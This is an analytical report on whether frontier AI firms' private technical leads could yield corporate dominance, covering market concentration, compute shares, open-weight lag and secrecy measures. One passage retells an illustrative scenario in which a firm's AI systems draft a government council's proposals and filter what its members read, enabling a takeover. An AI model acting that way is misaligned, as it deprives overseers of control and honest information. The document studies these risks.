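# Concentration of AI Capability in a Few Firms, and Whether a Private Technical Lead Could Give One of Them Corporate Dominance

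## The claim, step by step, and the ideas it rests on

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and in late 2026 only a handful of firms build them. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked models on a composite of nine evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, took the top five places, and Google came next. Such rankings leave out the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models much stronger than anything they sell.

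Together, those two facts raise the worry that one of these firms might turn an ability nobody else has into lasting control of markets, or into power on the scale of a state's. People who argue about whether this could happen often have different parts of the question in mind.

### How firms make and sell frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The model learns from data instead of following rules written by its developer. In the first stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes the model using human ratings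 of its answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an attempt passes a test. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a system is used, while earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data.

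Training leaves the developer with a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and everyone else has to repeat the training or pay for access. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file for anyone to download and run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their best models.

Training a model and running it (called "inference") both take huge numbers of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors of the kind Nvidia sells. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". Google designs its own chips and owns data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, including Google, so a developer's supplier can also be its competitor. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) describes the industry as a stack of four layers, with compute at the bottom, followed by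 data, models and applications. GPT-4, for example, was a model that most people used through the ChatGPT application.

Customers either subscribe to an application or connect their own software to the model and pay by the token. For Claude Fable 5.2, the top model on the index in November, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At those rates, a 2,000-token summary of a 10,000-token document costs 16 cents. Longer jobs cost much more. The average task in the index took the model 44 minutes and cost $26.54.

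Spending more on computation also gets better work from the same weights. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much its user spends to run it. The firm that owns the model pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price.

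The main developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Kimi). The Chinese firms make the strongest open-weight models. In October, the best of those already available for download scored 32, against 58 for the leader.

### Six premises

For a private lead to end in one firm's dominance, six things have to be true.

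1. A few firms hold nearly all frontier capability.
2. One of them can build up a large private lead, meaning a gap over its rivals that rests on models or methods not available outside the firm.
3. The lead lasts, or grows.
4. Rivals cannot follow, because they lack the hardware or the people.
5. The firm can convert its lead into power over prices and customers, and that into power of a wider kind.
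6. Nobody outside the firm stops it: no court, regulator or government.

Any of these can fail while the other five hold. Capability may be less concentrated than a single ranking suggests. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests in the October index, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed the leader by 12 points overall. Which model leads also depends on who designs the test. In November, while Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design, law and quantitative trading.

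Having a strong unreleased model does not by itself put a firm ahead of all its rivals. Mills's sources describe such models at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two firms' models are equally good, neither firm leads the other, even if both are ahead of everyone else.

The argument that a lead would grow depends on AI doing AI research. A better model would help its owner build the next one sooner, which would speed up the one after that, so the firm that started first would move further ahead. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats this loop as one of the main ways a single developer could get far ahead, but grants that it may never start, or may die out and let competitors catch up. It also suggests that the hardware barrier could fall if progress shifts from expensive pre-training towards computation at the time of use, because more firms may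 then be able to afford to work at the frontier. A lead might last for years and still earn its owner little, if competition keeps forcing the firm to pass improvements on to customers. Even if a firm kept its lead and profited from it, a government might still break it up or take it over.

The conclusion depends on six premises, which should affect how confident anyone is in it. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming all the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 26% chance. At 90% each, it would be 53%. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because the premises are related. A chip shortage, for instance, both concentrates capability and holds followers back. A sceptic who estimates each premise separately and multiplies the results as though they were unrelated will get a number that is too low.

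If one step in the argument fails, that rules out only one route to concentration. A firm could still dominate through its data centres or its hold on customers without a technical lead, and many firms in the history of innovation have done something similar.

### Share, power, dominance and decisive advantage

People use "dominance" for outcomes of very different sizes, and they often cite evidence for a small one to support a claim about a large one.

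High market share measures sales over some period. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, launched it in the United States in 1973 and led the market. It lost that lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year, as the economist David Teece recounts in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices above competitive levels, or its quality below them, without losing its customers. In insulin, for example, the formulation patents of Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk expired more than two decades ago, so anyone may now use those formulations. Yet Azoulay and colleagues find that the two firms still dominate the market because of their brands, distribution and related assets.

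A firm has corporate dominance when it can set terms across many markets for years and rivals have no realistic way to displace it. Apple and Google come fairly close with smartphones. They control the two main operating systems, so a company that wants to reach people through an app has to accept their terms, whether it sells games or banking. But the two compete with each other, and Android phones have kept the price of iPhones somewhat in check. No existing firm is anywhere near dominating a whole economy. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

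Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. No one has ever held such a lead, but an illustrative scenario from 80,000 Hours describes how a company might gain one. In the scenario, a US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and rivals, some of them Chinese, set off the same runaway progress within months. The US government responds by merging all American AI development under a secret council. Apex uses its head start to win three of the nine seats and to supply the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, its executives and those of one other company could together seize the council and dictate terms to other countries. They see no need to, because their systems already draft most of the proposals and filter what the other members read.

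In that story, Apex is only months ahead technically, and it gains power by using that time to secure a position inside the state. A short lead can be enough if its owner can quickly convert it into something lasting. Premise 3 can therefore be weaker, but the argument then depends more on the conversion in premise 5 and the outside checks in premise 6.

A firm need not reach the four outcomes in order. For example, a company that kept its best model entirely for its own use would have no share of the market for such models, and a competition authority that counted only sales would have no sales of that model to count.

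### Who profits from an invention

The first firm to develop an innovation often earns little from it, while imitators, customers and suppliers do well. Teece (1986) offered an explanation in *Profiting from technological innovation*, which economists and management scholars have used ever since.

It depends mainly on two things. The first is appropriability, which is how well the innovator can keep imitators from copying the invention. This depends partly on the law and partly on the kind of knowledge involved, since people can copy written knowledge far more easily than know-how that only a skilled person can demonstrate. Teece's example of tight appropriability is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. His example of weak appropriability is the simplex algorithm, a published mathematical method that anyone can use to solve planning problems.

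The other is complementary assets, the things an innovator needs besides the invention to make money from it, such as factories, distributors, service engineers and a trusted name. Some are generic, like the equipment for making running shoes, apart from the moulds for the soles. Others are specialised, tied so closely to the innovation that they are slow to build and risky to rent, because an owner who has committed capital to one product has little use for it elsewhere.

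Who profits depends on the combination of appropriability and assets. When appropriability is tight, even an innovator that starts with none of the right assets has time to build or buy them before anyone copies it. When appropriability is loose and the assets are generic, imitators enter and much of the gain goes to customers through competition. When appropriability is loose and the assets are specialised, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the assets, and in the rare case where incumbents have a complete monopoly over them, they could take all of it. The assets matter little while rival designs are still competing, but once one design has won, firms compete on price and scale, and ownership of the assets determines who profits.

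EMI had the wrong combination. Its scanner was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training, support and servicing, none of which EMI could provide well. Competitors could take the machine apart and copy its main features. General Electric and a company called Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the engineers and the reputation. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. Imitation was not EMI's only trouble, since new federal approval rules for expensive hospital purchases had also shrunk the market in 1977. In October 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries. Teece's opposite case is the IBM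 PC of 1981, which had nothing advanced in its architecture or components and shipped more than 500,000 units by the end of 1984.

Azoulay and colleagues applied this scheme to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, in a working paper of May 2024 that appeared as a book chapter the following year. Their reasoning has held up better than their examples, which come from a market that has since changed. GPT-4 was then the leading model, and their example of massive spending was Meta's plan for 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $10 billion.

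They think patents contribute little to appropriability. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and anyone could build on it. Secrecy protects innovations better, because firms can withhold their weights, training data and methods. Practical know-how also helps, because choosing a model's architecture and training settings involves a lot of trial and error that textbooks do not cover. They compare this with early genetic engineering, which spread slowly because newcomers had to learn it in the lab from people who already knew how. They judge that pioneers enjoy fairly tight appropriability, but also that neither patents nor secrecy will keep innovative entrants out for long. Both can be true if secrecy only delays entrants.

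A leak in March 2023 provided a natural experiment. About a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, the weights appeared on an internet forum. Outsiders produced a string of improved versions within a month, and by the end of the year 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups derived from Llama. But customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leak had not given outsiders the means to train and serve the next model.

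Azoulay and colleagues expect those means to decide the matter. They list six complementary assets: compute, the capacity to serve a model to large numbers of users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, large stocks of non-public training data, and data network effects, whereby feedback from users improves the model and attracts more users. They thought it too early to say whether data network effects would be significant. They predict that tight control of these assets will leave a few firms in charge of the model layer and confine newcomers to applications. They saw the best hope for a different result in a "rogue" giant that gave its models away for its own reasons, and they had Meta in mind. By October 2026, Chinese developers were making the strongest open-weight models.

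They therefore forecast an oligopoly rather than a single dominant firm. In their forecast the barrier to competitors is assets, whereas in the private-lead claim it is a secret. In Teece's terms, the value of a secret that will leak is the time it gives its owner to gather the other assets. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, was even more pessimistic about pioneers of general-purpose technologies, which, like steam or electricity, come to be used across the economy. These pioneers can typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value they create, because so much of it goes to the industries that use the technology. He classed AI as a possible future general-purpose technology.

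Very capable AI could undermine one assumption in this argument, which is that Teece's innovator has to get service engineers, sales staff and production know-how from somewhere, usually from people who can bargain for a share. Azoulay and colleagues maintain that nothing is inherently special about AI as an industry. 80,000 Hours takes the contrary view, arguing that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run, but an organisation with a large enough AI workforce might do things on that scale with very few. If that is right, the invention would supply part of its own complementary assets, and the main question is how large a part. A model might well have trained EMI's customers, answered their service calls and helped design the next scanner. It is much less clear that it could have given EMI a factory or General Electric's standing with hospitals.

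## How concentrated AI capability is, layer by layer

The first premise was that a few firms hold nearly all frontier capability. A standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four firms with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so if one of the four grew to 70% and the others shrank to 10% each, the score would rise to 5,200.

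Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

### The index at five layers

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the index for the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. Concentration is lowest among finished models, the layer customers see.

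| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one part. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu has no full concentration index for finished AI chips, but one firm's 86% share would alone contribute nearly 7,400 points.

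These scores are lower bounds because Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms named in the data. The packaging score, for example, is 90², with nothing added for the remaining 10%.

The high scores near the bottom of the supply chain matter less for the private-lead claim than they might seem. ASML and TSMC do not build frontier models, and all the main developers use chips that depend on them, so a shortage at either company holds back every developer at once. A shortage helps one developer only if it gets more of the supply than its rivals, by paying more, ordering earlier or designing its own chips.

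Suppliers refusing to sell is a bigger threat at these layers than high prices. If a material makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1% to that cost, but running out of it stops production. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal some chips need, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

### What usage and release counts miss

The score of 1,150 for models comes from a single day of data, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied the same service in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and warn that its customers are mostly young, start-up-minded app developers. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, and the data do not include people who chat with ChatGPT.

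The index also counts a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, and that most use is of models well below the frontier. In December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on a scale where the best model scored above 0.7. Translation and role-play, for example, seldom need the best model.

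Usage can therefore change a lot while capability rankings stay much the same. Open models accounted for about 25% of OpenRouter tokens in December 2025. By July 2026, according to Akimitsu, open-weight models from Chinese developers alone accounted for about 66%. Yet in June 2026, Anthropic's best model, which is closed, led every other firm's best model by nearly five points on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index.

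Counting releases is a worse measure, because a developer that publishes ten middling models counts ten times as much as one that publishes a single, far stronger model. Akimitsu counts the frontier models that each developer released in 2025 and gets an index of only about 490, the equivalent of 20 equal firms. The same kind of count gives more than 5,000 for the first months of 2026 when developers are grouped by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

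*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft 30%, with both companies' products running on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. If the two companies are treated as one supplier, their combined share contributes 69² = 4,761 points, about four times Akimitsu's usage score. The difference is partly because GPT-4 had few serious rivals at the time, and partly because the spending figures cover dollars across the whole market instead of tokens on one platform. Neither measure counts models that their developers have not released.

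### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Compute is closer to what the premise is about, since no firm can train or run a frontier model without it. To add up different chips, the research group Epoch AI (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The rates come from specification sheets, so performance on real work can differ.

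Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch starts with each manufacturer's chip sales and divides the chips among owners using financial filings, capital spending, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

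Meta owns roughly 10%, which leaves about 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Depending on how those three divide that share, the HHI for ownership would be between 1,150 and 1,500, excluding smaller owners. That is below the agencies' threshold, even though five companies own most of the supply.

Companies that own AI compute do not necessarily use it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and Google assigns about half of its own to its cloud business. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave an estimate for each of the five in September. The last column below divides those estimates by 16 million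 H100-equivalents, Epoch's reference figure for the chips then running worldwide.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
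| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The world total is uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and Epoch's estimate that 16 million were running assumes a delay of one quarter. If the delay was two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' combined share was 51% rather than 38%.

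The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it used, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling and the power each server draws (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to produce the interval. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million.

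The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widened the interval around its estimate because OpenAI had reason to skew the number. Reported spending suggests a lower figure, since Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI rather than to uses like choosing advertisements.

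At the end of 2025, no developer had a large enough lead in compute to shut the others out. OpenAI had 28% of the five developers' combined total, and the uncertainty range for its estimate overlaps heavily with DeepMind's. More than half of the world's AI compute probably went to other uses, so a newcomer with enough money could in principle have rented as much as a frontier developer uses.

Compute may be becoming more concentrated in the leading AI developers. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI offers a naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Growth at that pace would need enormous capital, but Anthropic has already agreed to rent the whole of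 Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI built for its own models. A developer with fast-growing revenue can therefore take over a competitor's compute without buying the company.

### How far behind the followers are

Concentration also depends on how soon everyone else gets the leading firms' capabilities. The best open-weight models are a useful measure because they show what is available outside those firms.

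Epoch AI compared open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and the average capability gap was 8 points. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the average lag at around three months.

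The lag is longer on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Z.ai. The lag was about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks across many kinds of ability found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers don't have access to.

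Some of this disagreement comes from testing different skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short cyber tasks, a gap of four months, and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks, a gap of seven months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model in cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

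Another likely cause of the difference between public and private benchmarks is that public questions end up in training data and developers tune their models for well-known tests. If makers of open models do this more than the large closed labs, public scores will overstate open models' relative ability, and their true lag on ordinary work will be closer to the longer figure. Part of the difference may instead come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions secret, researchers often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores.

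The estimated lag also depends on how months are counted. The 17-benchmark analysis measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that DeepSeek's R1 reached on 20 January 2025, so each of those counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The average excludes scores that no open model has reached yet. It therefore shows how old the abilities of today's best open models are, but not how long those models will need to match today's best closed ones, which nobody can measure yet.

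The estimates differ on whether the lag of open-weight models is shrinking. AISI's estimate is four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Both findings could be right, since AISI's covers cyber skills and the other covers a broad mix. Anyone can probably download a given capability four to ten months after a leading firm starts selling it. The lag is longer when counted from when the firm first had the capability internally.

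The gaps among the leading firms are smaller. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at 53, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48. Anthropic had led by nearly five points in June. The third-best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 42.

The best downloadable model scored only 32 on the October index, which used a changed set of tests. Models already downloaded do not get worse in a month, so the fall from 42 or more must come largely from the change in tests. Capability gaps in points therefore mean little when compared across different versions of the index.

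### Why so few firms reach the frontier

Korinek and Vipra attribute the small number of competitors to the structure of costs. A developer pays a large fixed cost to pre-train a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each kind of use, and then a low cost for each answer. The average cost therefore falls as sales grow. Suppose a model costs $500 million to build and $2 to run for every million tokens. If a firm sells a billion of these million-token units, its average cost is $2.50 per unit, including 50 cents for building the model. If it sells only 50 million units, its average cost is $12, including $10 for building the model.

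Economists call this an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because one model can correct prose, check code and plan a holiday. A firm that has paid for a model to serve programmers can enter another line of business for little more than the cost of adapting the model, while a specialist would have to pay to build one from scratch.

Fixed costs also limit how many firms a market can support. If customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each firm $5 billion a year, six firms can break even. If that margin then doubles while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, only four can. Korinek and Vipra see the rising cost of models as a growing push towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They note that the market is growing too, and do not claim to know whether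 it will grow faster than costs.

Korinek and Vipra worry more about tipping, in which a contested market swings to one or two firms and stays there. Many online platform markets tipped after the early 2000s. Rivals lost money for years hoping to be the survivor, most gave up, and those that remained could charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra compare the forces behind that pattern with conditions in AI.

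Economies of scale and scope are at least as strong in AI as they were for platforms. Network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger signs up, whereas a social network is worthless without other members. User data helps improve models, but most quality gains come from elsewhere, and a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon stops helping. Habit discourages users from switching in both cases. The only force with no counterpart among platforms is the feedback loop of AI doing AI research, which is also the only one that would turn a purely technical lead into a larger one.

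Korinek and Vipra also worry about foreclosure, where a firm that controls an input denies it to rivals or offers it on worse terms. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and they thought it could use that position to cripple OpenAI. Since then OpenAI has signed contracts with other cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, and by Epoch's estimate it used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025. The foreclosure they feared has mostly not happened, perhaps because data centre owners compete for large customers.

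Events since the first version of their paper count against the tipping argument. That version, from September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 had a significant lead and OpenAI made most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. On a popular ranking in which users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, the top two models were 37 points apart, which means users preferred the leader about 55% of the time. xAI held third place 17 months after its founding. A new firm with enough money could evidently catch up, though by 2026 xAI was renting out one of its main data centres to Anthropic.

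### Why the lead keeps changing hands

More hopefully, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 publication by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the number of model developers at what it calls the AI economic frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically stays there for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

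The economic frontier includes more models than the capability frontier. A model is on the economic frontier if no other model offers the same quality for less, so a cheap model of middling ability can qualify alongside the most capable one. The presence of eight developers on this frontier therefore does not show that all eight could build the best model. The finding is good evidence that most buyers have a choice, but weaker evidence that newcomers can compete at the top.

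The OECD draws partly on Demirer and colleagues, whose OpenRouter data show the turnover in detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed the most capable model for about a year. From April 2024, new models took the lead more often and by smaller margins. Use shifted just as quickly. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of all tokens that month. The same ten had around 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had come out. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of any developer at some point in 2025.

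However, turnover among models overstates turnover among firms. The number of developers with closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number with open models grew to 75. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly took users from older Sonnet models. In data from Microsoft's cloud, most companies using several models still sent more than 90% of their work to one. Many of these customers did leave in 2025, but a rival has to offer something clearly better or cheaper to win them over.

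High fixed costs and rapid turnover are compatible if a few firms can afford to compete and none can keep the lead for long. Such a market is an oligopoly, as Azoulay and colleagues had forecast, and it supports the first premise only if that premise is about a group of firms. A few firms hold nearly all frontier capability, but the public evidence suggests that no single firm does.

The OECD does not expect competition among models to last on its own. It thinks the risks from concentrated inputs and vertical integration will probably grow, and it identifies a newer risk that developers may give their most capable models only to selected customers. Large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity or finance could then have tools that their smaller competitors cannot buy, even as the models on general sale keep getting better and cheaper.

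## How a firm keeps a lead private, and how large the hidden gap is

Anthropic already sells its best public model in the selective way that worries the OECD. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that run on the same model and cost the same. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want to use the model for good in those fields, such as security teams and medical researchers, have to apply for Mythos. The difference matters only in those fields, so for most work Fable customers get everything Mythos customers get.

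Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company kept the model off general sale and gave it to participants in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. By mid-July this had grown into a two-tier arrangement, with Fable 5 released to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When somebody asked Fable 5 about a restricted topic, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

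OpenAI has also divided access by topic. In September it said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to the Axios article *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Keeping a capability inside the firm

A firm protects a model best by not releasing it. Outsiders then cannot test it or copy its answers, and may not know it exists. The firm gives up sales but can still use the model internally. Anthropic, for example, has an unreleased model it calls Model 2. Staff use it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself), according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

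A firm can also sell what a model produces and keep the model to itself. Mills reports that some people see this as a way to handle models too dangerous to release. Frontier models would stay inside the companies, and customers would benefit through products for business, science or mathematics.

A firm that sells access to its model can still hide how the model reaches its answers. Current models write out their working at length before they reply, in what is called a reasoning trace. Rivals would want these traces because a model trained on them learns the steps as well as the result. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary of the trace. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document, describes a further measure for Fable 5. Between actions, an agent writes short notes about what it is doing. If a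 note is between 50 and 500 tokens long, a small model rewrites it as a shorter paraphrase. This lets customers follow the work without giving rivals the original wording to train on.

Contracts add a legal barrier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service both forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and a firm can enforce this one only if it identifies the customer, shows what they did with the outputs and brings them to court. That is hard if the customer is in another country and used a false name.

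Trade-secret law also applies to people who never signed anything. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a firm can sue over valuable information that it took reasonable steps to keep secret, if someone got it by improper means such as theft, bribery or a breach of a duty of secrecy. A firm can use the Act against an engineer who takes its training code, for example. The Act does not count independent discovery or reverse engineering as improper, so a firm cannot use it against a rival whose own engineers work out the same method.

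The weights need the tightest security. rud.is lists ten controls from Anthropic's report. For example, two people have to approve any access to the weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Another control limits how fast data can leave the network. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice.

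Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not claim that they would stop a sophisticated insider, or a state that attacks through several software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. A private lead may therefore be fairly safe from commercial rivals but not from a determined government.

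### Evidence that stronger models exist

Mills's report is the broadest evidence of a hidden gap between a firm's best internal model and the best one it sells. Her sources say recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, with rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. Staff are arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. Neither company disputed the gap in the replies she quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

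More than two dozen people at or near two companies are unlikely to have made up the same models. They may still exaggerate how strong the models are, since people who fear a technology tend to dwell on its most alarming results. None of them gives a figure for the gap.

Mathematics gives firmer evidence, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that found it. In autumn 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a more than 150-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. At the time of those results, each company had a highly capable model that nobody else could use.

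It is harder to say how much of that ability came from a better model and how much from running it for longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, looks at one research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. Those tokens would cost about $1,250 at the highest public list price of $40 per million. Someone using a $200 monthly subscription to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. Parekh concludes that AI looks different to people inside the laboratories partly because they use so much more of it.

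This may well explain why researchers and ordinary subscribers have such different impressions, but it explains much less about a lead over competitors. Any company can spend $1,250 on an important problem, and OpenAI and Google have plenty of compute. If a public model could prove the Riemann hypothesis for that price, a customer would probably have done it already.

Even so, nobody can say how many months of lead the proof represents. That would require knowing when a model on general sale could first have produced the same proof with the same budget and the same help from mathematicians. Researchers can't run that test on any model trained after the proof came out, because the proof may be in its training data. The known successes are also a selected sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones the models fail to solve.

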